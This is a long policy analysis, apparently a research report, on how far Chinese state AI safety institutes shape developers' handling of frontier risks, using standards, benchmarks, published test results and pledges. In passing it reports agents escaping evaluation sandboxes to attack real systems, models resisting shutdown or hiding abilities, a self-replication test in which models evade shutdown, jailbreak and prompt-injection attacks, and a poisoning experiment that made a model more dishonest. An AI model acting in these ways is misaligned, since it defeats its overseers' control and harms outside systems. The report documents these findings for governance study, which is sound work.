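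Part of the reason may be technical. A standard needs a test that different laboratories can run with roughly the same result, and the methods for testing deception or loss of control are still new. The institutes could supply TC260 with a method it lacks, and this is probably their best chance of changing what companies must do. The Shanghai laboratory has run such tests for its own reports, and in February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its AI Safety Benchmark.

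### Who drafts, and where the passages come from

TC260 names the drafters at the front of many of its documents. A TC260 draft practice guide on the secure use of AI applications, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), lists 22 organisations, followed by "etc." They include the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, which appears to be the Shanghai AI Laboratory under its registered name, as well as CNCERT, several bodies under CAC and MIIT, and two state-owned banks. The guide also names about 50 individual drafters. One is called Zhang Zhen, which is also the name of CNCERT's vice-chair in the working group.

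Six of the 22 are technology companies: ByteDance's cloud arm Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Ant Group, Kuaishou and Xiaomi. So at least two of the eight developers most relevant here, ByteDance and Alibaba, helped write the draft. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu are not among the named organisations. The guide covers everyday applications, and different companies may well have helped write the framework itself. Xinhua reported only that companies took part.

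Companies also help draft standards, which makes institute influence harder to establish. Suppose Northbank, the invented start-up, sends an engineer to a drafting team that includes someone from the Shanghai laboratory. The engineer proposes a check that Northbank already runs, and the team accepts it. The standard comes out a year later, and Northbank complies fully. An outsider would see a company following a standard that carries a state laboratory's name, although the company itself proposed the check.

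Tracing a passage of the framework to institute research is harder still. The obvious candidate for a source is the Shanghai laboratory's work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assessed models for five dangers: cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. Zhou co-wrote the report, which came out in February, seven months before version 3.0. TC260's passages on cyberattacks, models that deceive evaluators and AI that improves itself largely overlap with three of the five.

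This makes influence plausible, but laboratories in several countries study the same dangers. TC260 also attributes its examples of models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities to "industry reports" and names no institute. The Shanghai laboratory is a state laboratory whose director chairs TC260's own working group, so the drafters would probably have credited it if they had used its examples. They seem more likely to have taken them from public accounts of incidents and tests at AI companies.

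The framework draws much more clearly on Xi's speech to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. TC260 published the framework two months later. In the English version given in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The framework's principle on preventing loss of control repeats that passage almost word for word in Chinese, including the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times. A comparison with Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) shows that the preface also takes its guiding principle from the speech, which is to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is safe and controllable.

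### What CAC said about loss of control

CAC gave its own view on 1 September 2026, two weeks before the framework came out. At a press conference, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five kinds of AI risk (Guangming Online, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). The first was the technology's built-in unreliability. On the second, Wang said a risk of "extreme loss of control" was emerging and called for a high degree of vigilance. The others were the dangers of agents such as OpenClaw, misuse, and "technological hegemony" by certain countries.

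Wang gave two reasons for concern about loss of control. The first was that some frontier models had become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, which makes cyberattacks easier. The second was that several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents in which agents got around their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) during safety evaluations and attacked real outside systems. Wang did not name the companies, but the description fits incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. In the published account, Wang cited no finding by the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT or any other Chinese institute.

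Wang's remark on biology was much narrower than the one on loss of control. Wang said AI lowers the barrier to entry in ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, and could lead people to cross ethical lines in research. The remark was listed under misuse, between harmful online content and job losses, and the account does not mention weapons. Concordia AI's headline about the regulator flagging risks in AI and biology is accurate, but it could suggest that CAC had warned about engineered pandemics.

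Wang also accused certain countries, under the heading of hegemony, of producing false test reports on large models to smear other countries' technology. CAC evidently sees some foreign testing as hostile. That may help the Chinese institutes, because a regulator that distrusts foreign evaluations needs domestic ones more. It may also make the institutes more reluctant to publish bad results about Chinese models, because foreign critics could quote them.

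The statement matters mostly because it came from an official at CAC, which can block a chatbot. Wang's public mention of loss of control gives companies some reason to expect questions about it, but Wang announced no new test or duty for them.

### Institutes or officials

The visible evidence fits better with officials setting the agenda and institute staff filling in the detail than with the institutes setting it. If officials set the agenda, official documents should follow speeches and incidents, whereas if the institutes did, the documents should also take up risks that only institute research had raised. Xi's phrases open version 3.0, OpenClaw came before the push on agents, and Wang's warning about loss of control rested on incidents at technology companies.

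The dates also show that the Shanghai framework did not bring frontier risk into official documents. The framework dates from July 2025, and TC260 had already mentioned weapons knowledge and loss of human control in September 2024. The framework may have sharpened later versions of those documents.

The institutes have not all pushed in the same direction either. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank published a report on AI safety in late 2025 that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. Less than a year later, CAC called for a high degree of vigilance, which suggests that officials did not simply adopt the think tank's view. Geopolitechs also wrote in 2025 that many academic discussions of AI governance had limited influence on policy.

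The best argument on the other side is that Xi's speeches have drafters too, and that he did not form his view on loss of control without advice. That advice would have reached the leadership in private, perhaps years before the phrase appeared in a speech. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation with the China specialists Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan, offers some support. It describes groups inside China that raised these issues and gained some traction with the leadership, which has not made up its mind. By that account, experts helped put frontier risk on the agenda, and officials then decided how much to do about it.

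This seems plausible, and the public record cannot rule it out, because a copied phrase shows only the last step in how a text was written. But "groups inside China" could include university professors, retired diplomats and Concordia AI as well as state institutes. There is much better evidence that the institutes help to write the documents than that they choose the subjects. The evidence that they choose the subjects would be stronger if the working group issued a standard on deception or biological misuse that used an institute's own tests and was not prompted by a speech or a foreign incident.

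## Tests that companies sign up for at CAICT

CAICT can test models without waiting for a national standard. Since April 2024 it has run its own set of tests, the AI Safety Benchmark, for which companies can volunteer their products. If a state institute's findings change what developers do, this is one of the likelier places to see it. But the tests that companies register for have mostly covered everyday product security. The test that came closest to frontier risk used downloadable models, which CAICT could have obtained without the developers' cooperation.

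### From registration to certificate

CAICT opens a round of testing by publishing a call and recruits companies through the AIIA. In the call for the first batch of 2026, which ChinAI described in March, CAICT scheduled testing for June and July and said it would then issue certificates and publish results. Signing up can be easy. For a different kind of assessment in 2026, of customer-service platforms, CAICT asked interested organisations to scan a QR code and fill in a form by 30 June.

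Suppose Northbank, the invented start-up, sells a coding assistant and, as a member of the AIIA, sees the call. It registers for the coding category and gives CAICT access to its model in June. CAICT's testers run their prompts, grade the answers and issue a certificate, which Northbank can show to customers. CAICT then publishes figures for the whole group, and Northbank's model may appear as one unnamed model among a dozen.

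Northbank chooses which product to enter, so if its coding assistant were easy to misuse, it could register its phone app instead. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, noted in *Abandoned?* that CAICT does not publicly attribute scores to specific companies. A bad result therefore does little harm to a company's public reputation, and the company can still advertise a good one.

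This probably makes it easier to recruit companies, but it also removes much of the pressure to fix what the testers find. Some companies may fix problems anyway. An engineer who learns from a test that the company's model writes working malware may well fix the model without telling anyone, and outsiders would not know that CAICT had played a part.

### What the benchmark has covered

CAICT gave figures for the benchmark in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. It launched the benchmark with more than 30 organisations. The tests draw on over a million items and more than 20 methods of attack, such as hidden instructions that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The items fall into three broad areas: red lines, data security and social ethics.

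The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a "safety" test may be about a phone's defences against hackers. The table covers the main rounds of testing that Ding and Concordia AI have described.

| Round | What CAICT tested or planned to test | Nearest approach to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A broad first set of safety topics | Items headed "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity" |
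| Fourth quarter of 2024 | Nine multimodal and seven language models, under attacks such as prompt injection | Whether safeguards survive an attack |
| First quarter of 2025 | Hallucination | None |
| July 2025 | 15 coding models | Help with cyberattacks |
| First quarter of 2026 | Agents that run on a user's own device | Whether agents refuse malicious tasks |
| June and July 2026 (planned) | Coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and others | Coding models |

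Ding concluded in 2025 that the benchmark was shrinking, but later found that he had missed the coding tests. Concordia AI still describes the results published in 2025 as narrower than the original framework, which seems fair, since they covered only hallucination and coding. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that all 15 models in the hallucination tests gave false answers more than 10 percent of the time. For models that also handle images, CAICT put the rate above 30 percent. These rates would matter to a hospital choosing a model, but they have little to do with frontier risk.

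CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark on 10 February 2026. It added sections on agents, on particular industries such as energy and finance, and on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. CAICT had already included a 2.0 framework with a frontier section in its January report and dated it to 2025, so it planned the section before the OpenClaw warnings in February and well before Xi's speech in July. This is some evidence that the institute acted on its own initiative, although TC260 had been listing loss of control since 2024.

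The published tests do not yet cover all of the new framework. In the first quarter of 2026, CAICT found that on-device agents rarely generated harmful content, but that many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This finding is somewhat relevant to misuse. For June and July, Ding highlighted tests of coding models, smartphones, development platforms, automated agent testing and how much coding an AI can do by itself. None of these clearly tests for deception or for help with biological weapons. Concordia AI found that the categories announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, and said it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

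### CAICT's own priorities

CAICT's November 2025 safety report, mentioned earlier, helps to explain the gap. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked dangers by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. It gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, below data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because the leaks are much more likely, though less severe. CAICT did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

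The report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those dangers in public. CAICT also observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

CAICT describes its own benchmark in much the same way. In its January 2026 report, it listed the benchmark under content safety and said the benchmark helps companies keep to compliance red lines. Its examples of testing for dangerous capabilities were American: METR, an independent tester, and the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up. For evidence that models resist being shut down, it cited Palisade Research's experiments on OpenAI's models. The report therefore gave Chinese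 developers mostly American research on loss of control.

### The coding-model test of July 2025

The coding test is the most relevant here because it directly measured a frontier risk, namely help with cyberattacks. CAICT tested 15 open-weight models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. It released the ratings in July 2025 and the full results with its November report.

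The testers started with code from real open-source projects and used it to build risky requests. They then added attack prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. CAICT says that the resulting set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 basic functions and 13 methods of attack. AI Safety in China gives the results for three types of task:

- **Text to code.** The tester describes a program in words and the model writes it. People without expert skills could obtain working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs needed no changes to do real harm. Against advanced prompt attacks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time.
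- **Code to code.** The tester supplies a program and asks the model to rewrite it for a malicious purpose. The models resisted 53.7 percent of the time.
- **Code to text.** The model turns code into a written description. It made errors, but CAICT judged the potential for misuse to be lower.

CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk (apparently its best grade), three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. These ratings are hard to interpret because the tests covered malfunctions as well as misuse. A model might do badly because it readily writes malware, or partly because its ordinary code is full of mistakes.

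The anonymity is also incomplete. Only four of the 15 models did better than medium, and nine were Qwen models, so at least five Qwen models must have received a medium or high rating. From the totals alone, the DeepSeek and Zhipu models could all have been among the best four or all among the rest.

The percentages would be worrying for any product on sale, but they do not measure how much the models add to what an attacker can already do. Concordia AI's account gives no figure for what the same people could have done with a search engine or an older model. A successful break-in also takes more than working attack code.

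The results also don't show that the three companies took part. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAICT could have run the whole test without telling Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek. Neither ChinAI nor Concordia AI reports whether the companies registered. CAICT may have chosen at least some of the models itself, since nine of them were Qwen models and a company that wanted a certificate would more likely have entered its best one or two. Foreign testers also publish results on Chinese models. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which is little evidence that Z.ai defers to Washington.

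The same caution applies to closed models, because a tester can often pay for access like any other customer. A certificate in a company's name would be better evidence of participation. Access to a model before its release would be stronger evidence still, because CAICT could not get it without the company's help.

### Whether anyone changed a model

ChinAI, Concordia AI and CAICT's January report do not describe any company changing a model because of the coding results. This is only weak evidence that none did, because much of the process is private. Alibaba could have received a detailed list of failures and used it to train the next Qwen. Even then, the older versions would remain available to download, with the same weaknesses.

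The coding category in the 2026 round offers a partial check. If CAICT repeated its method on newer models from the same companies, a large fall in the 32.7 percent figure would show that the newer models were harder to misuse. The reason would still be unclear, because developers also improve refusals to satisfy foreign customers or to pass CAC's review.

One documented fix involves CAICT. Concordia AI reports that researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw and published a patch. This shows that CAICT can find a flaw and help fix it. But the researchers wrote the patch themselves, and OpenClaw does not belong to any of the eight developers discussed here, so no Chinese developer had to decide whether to follow CAICT's advice.

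CAICT and Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, tested the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to ChinAI, they found that 6 percent of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". A filter that checks only the final answer could miss such material. Others later altered the model.

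This finding was about content compliance, and CAICT's partner was Ant. Since R1's weights are public, the two could have done the test without DeepSeek. CAICT describes a "safety fence" that Ant built for its assistant Zhixiaobao, with checks on users' intentions, emotions and topics. Because Ant builds such filters, it would naturally want to know what a popular model writes in its reasoning.

Huawei and Zhejiang University later produced a retrained version, DeepSeek-R1-Safe. TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* reports that it blocks nearly all of 14 common malicious threats and more than 40 percent of jailbreak attempts, which try to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Its scores on several ability tests stayed within 1 percent of the original's, so R1 could be made considerably stricter with little loss of performance. But the retrained version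 is poor evidence of deference to CAICT, because DeepSeek did not make it and the headline gives China's AI rules as the reason for it.

CAICT's other published warning about a reasoning model is harder to use because it leaves out the model's name and the starting rate of harmful output. CAICT reported that this rate rose 200 percent, or tripled, when testers tried to get the model, a Chinese one released in 2025, to misbehave. That could mean a rise from 1 percent to 3 percent or from 20 percent to 60 percent, and customers cannot ask the developer about it without knowing which model it was.

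### A second benchmark under the same ministry

The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under MIIT, is building the benchmark that the authorities began in July 2026. Chen reported that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to help. The notice came out on a Monday and applications were due the next day, so the centre may already have had partners in mind.

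The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Its testers will combine human oversight with stress tests and automated "fuzzing", which feeds a system many unusual inputs to see what breaks. They will look for data leaks, hallucinations and vulnerability to jailbreaks.

The plan also specifies 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national chatbot standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The centre says the platform should support industrial compliance. The most likely explanation is that the new benchmark will help companies prepare for CAC's requirements. If so, most of it will concern content, and a company that joins will get help with a legal duty.

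The centre justified the project by saying that current frameworks fail to meet complex governance needs. It did not name CAICT, but this sounds like criticism of it, since CAICT had released version 2.0 only five months earlier. Two institutes under one ministry may now compete for the same companies. Competition could improve the tests, but it may also let a company that dislikes one institute's questions take its product to the other.

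### Why companies sign up

Companies have said little in public about why they register, so their motives have to be inferred from what they stand to gain. The most obvious benefit is the certificate. Banks, hospitals and telecoms companies are buying AI systems that they cannot easily inspect, and CAICT reports that most banks run such models on their own premises to keep control of their data. A bank's procurement officer may find it much easier to approve a supplier with a certificate from a body under MIIT. Some of these buyers already work with CAICT, which thanks the Postal Savings Bank of China, China Mobile and China Unicom, among others, for helping with its January report.

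Companies probably also take part to gain goodwill. CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and ChinAI notes that the report's four authors are affiliated with CAICT, the AIIA, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. A company that cooperates with CAICT's testers therefore becomes known to people close to two ministries, and it risks little, particularly if any bad result stays anonymous.

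Taking part may also give a company some influence over the tests. CAICT built its benchmark with industry partners, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group. A voluntary test could later become part of a national standard. A company that joined early would know what to expect and might have argued for questions that its own models can pass.

All of these motives would lead a company to register even if it had no interest in CAICT's views on frontier risk. A company that deferred to CAICT might enter its strongest model in the new frontier section, even though a certificate there would impress few banks, or let CAICT test the model before release and then delay the launch because of a bad result. ChinAI and Concordia AI describe no such case in their accounts of CAICT's rounds.

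CAICT does not seem to think it has the industry's full cooperation. In the January report, it complained that companies were doing too little to build shared safety tests, that no mechanism existed for leading firms to take charge of the work, and that China had no authoritative, unified testing system. CAICT wants more participants, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. But it would have less reason to complain if the leading developers regularly followed its advice.

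## Tests that institutes run on released models

A state institute can test a released model without the developer's agreement, by downloading the weights or paying for access. For two reports, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models from seven of the eight developers discussed here, all except Baidu, for dangers such as cyberattacks and self-replication. The reports describe specific weaknesses that the companies could fix, but there is little sign that the companies took part in the tests or responded to them.

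### Two rounds of testing in Shanghai

The laboratory published its first report in July 2025, the same month as the Shanghai framework. The testers examined 18 models, including two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba, in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. They then used the framework's green, yellow and red zones. A developer can release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A developer with a red model should stop until it has reduced the risk.

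No model reached the red zone. All were green for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research, while most were yellow for persuasion. Several reasoning models were also yellow for self-replication or deception. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9 percent on questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, close to human experts' 79 percent.

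The advice for yellow models came too late for the eight Chinese ones, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had already published the models' weights and could no longer switch to a controlled release.

Version 1.5, from February 2026, covers 13 models, including eight Chinese ones from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the area covering biology and chemistry. This time they did not assign risk zones. The table gives three of their results for six of the Chinese models, with two American models for comparison.

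| Model | Developer | Cyberattack score, from 0 to 1 | Success at swaying another model's vote | Used malicious code despite a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 0.190 | 87.5% | 64.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 0.170 | 94.4% | 83.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 0.166 | 83.6% | 60.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.153 | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.075 | 91.7% | 89.2% |
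| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 0.063 | 71.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.335 | 77.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.280 | 65.3% | 20.8% |

The cyberattack score comes from PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets that a model tries to break into by itself. The American models in the table were clearly better at this. No model completed the longest attack, which required breaking into one network and using it to reach a second.

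The last column is more worrying for the Chinese developers. The testers set up 371 cases in which an agent looked for useful code online and found a repository containing malicious code. At first, every model accepted the code in more than 80 percent of cases. After the testers added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, Claude and Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost stopped accepting the malicious code, while the Chinese models still accepted it most of the time. Grok-4, from the American company xAI, also still accepted it in 70 percent of cases, so the difference is not simply between countries.

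Version 1.5 also adds a self-replication test, although the published results cover only older models. The model runs as a service on a cluster of computers, and an automatic process keeps shutting down copies of it. To succeed, the model has to set up a separate copy that the process won't shut down. DeepSeek-V3 did this in half of its runs, DeepSeek-R1 in none, and an older Claude model in 70 percent. The instructions told each model to keep its service available, so the test shows that some models will copy themselves to finish a job, but it is much weaker evidence that a model would try to survive for its own sake.

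### From a hacking task to a green rating

The cyber test in the first report shows how the laboratory turned raw results into a zone. The test used CyBench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. In each task, a model must break into a system or decode something to find a hidden string of text called a flag. The model works in a sealed environment with standard hacking tools and an internet connection. It gets one run at each task, with at most 30 messages and three chances to submit the flag.

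DeepSeek-R1 solved 25 percent of the tasks, or 10 out of 40, the highest share of any model. The laboratory defines the safety score as one minus the share solved:

safety score = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

The laboratory set the yellow line at 0.6. A model would fall below it by solving more than 40 percent of the tasks, or at least 17. R1 solved 10, so it was green.

That rating deserves caution. The laboratory proposed the yellow line from the same results, and every model fell on the safe side of it. A single run with a limit of 30 messages may also underestimate what a patient attacker could get out of a model. The testers wrote that they could not rule out that frontier models had crossed the yellow line. They set no numerical red line because they thought existing tests were too unrealistic to show when a model could cause real destruction.

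A model can also score as safe because it is weak. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the tasks and so got a perfect 1.0. A developer could improve its score by making its model worse at computer security, which few would do, or by training it to refuse such tasks, which would annoy the many customers who do legitimate security work.

In its report, the laboratory recommended that developers strengthen their protections for any model near or past the yellow line. If DeepSeek had delayed R1's successor and cited this recommendation, that would have been deference in the full sense. But the recommendation does not name a company or define "near".

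### Looking for the companies' part in it

The testers in the first report needed no special permission to use the models. They ran most of the open models on their own servers. They reached the closed models, along with DeepSeek's two and the largest Llama, through vendors' APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a model.

The models tested in Version 1.5 were all available before 31 January 2026. It does not explain how the testers got access to them, but ordinary access would have been enough, because six of the eight Chinese models have open weights and Alibaba and ByteDance sell access to the other two. With the weights, the testers could also retrain models without asking the developers. After they retrained a large Qwen model on data that was 1 percent misleading medical answers and otherwise clean, its rate of dishonest answers on an unrelated test rose by about 30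 percentage points.

Version 1.5 lists all its authors under the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It acknowledges colleagues and Concordia AI, but no model developer. It does not mention early access to a model or a company's reply to the results.

Two mistakes also suggest that the developers did not check the text. In the conclusions of the first report's cyber section, DeepSeek-V3 is listed as solving 25 percent of the CyBench tasks and R1 as solving 7.5 percent, but the results table lists 10 percent for V3 and 25 percent for R1. In version 1.5, the text states that no model got past an up-to-date firewall, but the table shows that three models, including MiniMax-M2.1, did so in one of three challenges. An engineer at DeepSeek or MiniMax who reviewed a draft would have had a good chance of noticing these mistakes. This is only modest evidence, though, because the authors missed them too.

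Neither report points to a private exchange with the companies afterwards, though a technical report would not normally mention one.

### The Beijing tests

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has a broader set of tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models, including some from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba, on 94 kinds of risk, from privacy and hate speech to self-replication and loss of human control. It repeated the tests with five methods of getting past a model's safeguards.

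Tong and colleagues ranked Anthropic's Claude models safest overall, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's level or close behind. Nearly all the models did well on basic content safety and industry-specific risks. They did much worse on risky behaviour by agents, dangerous scientific knowledge, social manipulation and catastrophic risks. The researchers think this is because developers have had longer to train their models against the older risks.

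The Chinese models are good at what CAC checks and poor at what it doesn't, and the American models had much the same gap. Chinese law therefore can't be the main reason for the gap, even though the results fit the Chinese content rules.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary V3.2. Tong and colleagues see this as support for a trade-off between reasoning ability and safety. But one pair of models is weak evidence for that, and DeepSeek may have given Speciale less safety training.

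DeepSeek looks better in the Beijing ranking than in the Shanghai cyber test, where R1 had the lowest safety score. The two tests covered different models and defined safety differently. The Shanghai score measures what a model can do, whereas much of the Beijing benchmark measures whether a model gives harmful answers or behaves badly. Tong and colleagues also criticise earlier tests, including the Shanghai laboratory's, for focusing on known dangers and relying too heavily on existing datasets. Because the institutes disagree about how to test safety, a developer that wanted to follow them would have to choose between them.

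None of the 21 authors lists a model developer as an employer. As in Shanghai, a model's presence on the list is not evidence that its developer took part.

The Beijing Academy of AI contributes less to frontier-risk testing than the Shanghai laboratory and has not produced a similar series of reports. Its model-scoring platform, FlagEval, is mainly known for comparing what models can do.

### The same tests from Washington and London

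American and British government testers have examined some of the same companies' models in much the same way. CAISI, the American centre, downloaded the model's weights from the public site Hugging Face for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which is dated three weeks after the model's release. It ran them on its own cloud servers rather than using Z.ai's API. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai had written and posted on the model's public page, so using it did not require Z.ai's cooperation.

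GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more useful comparison because it came before the weights were due out. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They say the way the model was hosted limited what they could run, and they describe no help from Moonshot. Test results published before the weights are therefore not enough to show that the developer cooperated.

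In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

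CAISI had run similar tests earlier. In 2025 it evaluated DeepSeek's models and criticised their security and censorship, and that November it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. None of this shows that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai defers to Washington or London. The Shanghai laboratory got access to Chinese models in ways that were equally open to foreigners, so its tests alone are no better evidence of deference. A Chinese company has more reason to listen to a Chinese state laboratory than to an American one, but only what the company did after the tests could show that it listened.

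CAISI also measured the abilities of several OpenAI and Anthropic models with some of their safeguards switched off, in versions that the public cannot use. The developers must have cooperated to make this possible. If the Shanghai laboratory reported testing an unprotected version of Doubao, that would be good evidence that ByteDance had taken part, but neither of its reports mentions such a test.

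Concordia AI, a private organisation, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which scores released models from Chinese and foreign companies on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The platform does not need the companies' consent either. But DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, rather than a state institute, to assess V4 Pro in the clearest public case of a leading Chinese developer inviting outsiders to test for frontier risks. DeepSeek may also have had a state institute test the model privately, but if so it has not published the results.

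### Grading one's competitors

Neither of the Shanghai reports covers the laboratory's own InternLM models, which is the most obvious problem with the laboratory as an evaluator. Readers can see how often Kimi K2 accepted malicious code but can't compare that rate with InternLM's.

The laboratory may have had an innocent reason for leaving out InternLM, which may not have been strong enough to count as a frontier model. However, the first report did include models as small as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama. People would also doubt a good score from a laboratory testing its own model, but the laboratory could have asked another institute to run the same tests on InternLM and published the results alongside the rest.

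The conflict of interest could bias the results in two directions. As a competitor, the laboratory gains if Alibaba's or Moonshot's models look unsafe. As a state body, it may prefer not to embarrass Chinese companies, particularly now that CAC accuses foreigners of smearing them with false test reports. The published numbers do not clearly fit either motive. The American models appear more dangerous at hacking, but several Chinese models look much worse on malicious code. The laboratory named them all, whereas CAICT kept the scores in its coding test anonymous.

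The laboratory's conflict of interest matters for deference even if its tests are fair. A manager at Moonshot who receives a bad result from a competitor has an easy reason to dismiss it, and may also hesitate to send the laboratory technical details that would help correct a mistake. CAISI does not train commercial models, so it does not have this conflict, although it belongs to a government that wants American AI companies to win.

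### When the next model does better

An outside test could still influence a developer, and comparing the finding with the developer's next model is the way to look for this. Z.ai is the best example so far. In the February report, GLM-4.7 accepted malicious code in 93 percent of cases, and in 60 percent after the reminder. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI tried to hijack it with publicly known attacks that hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None worked. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist new attacks for longer than the other open models CAISI tested.

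A state laboratory published a weakness, and four months later Z.ai released a model that was stronger in a related area. Deference would look roughly like this from outside. But the two tests are different, and a model that ignores a malicious email might still install malicious code. Z.ai also had other reasons to work on the problem. The official warnings about OpenClaw came out in the same months, and customers were starting to give agents access to their files and accounts.

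GLM-5.2 resisted attacks that would harm its own users, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks that could harm other people. Z.ai would probably have improved the model this way if it was mainly worried about its customers. If it had been following the Shanghai laboratory's advice on cyber risk, it would have had more reason to work on refusals too, although GLM-4.7's cyberattack score was low enough that Z.ai could have thought the advice did not yet apply.

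The laboratory could narrow the question by running its 371 malicious-code cases on GLM-5.2. If the model still accepted the code most of the time, that would suggest the laboratory's finding had little influence. If the acceptance rate had fallen sharply, the finding would be one plausible cause among several, and only Z.ai could say whether its engineers had read the report. The laboratory has also published possible remedies, including a training method that reduced a small Qwen model's average shift in opinion under persuasion by 62 percent. Such a distinctive method would be easier to trace than a general improvement if Alibaba used it in a later model and said where it came from.

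## Pledges, memberships and dialogues

Seven of the eight developers have signed safety commitments that CAICT organised. Signatures are firm evidence that a company participated, whereas an institute can test a company's model without asking. However, the commitments contain little on frontier risk, and a company would find them very hard to violate. Two of the eight also signed a more demanding pledge abroad, but neither had met its main requirement when outsiders last checked.

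### Who signed what

The foreign pledge came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories named in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025.

The main Chinese pledge followed in December 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) lists 17 signatories under their registered names, so MiniMax appears as Shanghai Xiyu. ByteDance signed through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. CAICT and other members of CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, issued a revised version in July 2025. The AIIA added a separate pledge on agents in February 2026.

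| Pledge | Convener | Companies | Wording on frontier risk | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | 16 at first, including Z.ai; MiniMax and 01.AI joined later | Set thresholds for intolerable risk; do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep it below them | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
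| AIIA safety commitments, December 2024 | CAICT, through the AIIA | 17, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai | Research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Disclose safety measures, with no deadline or set format |
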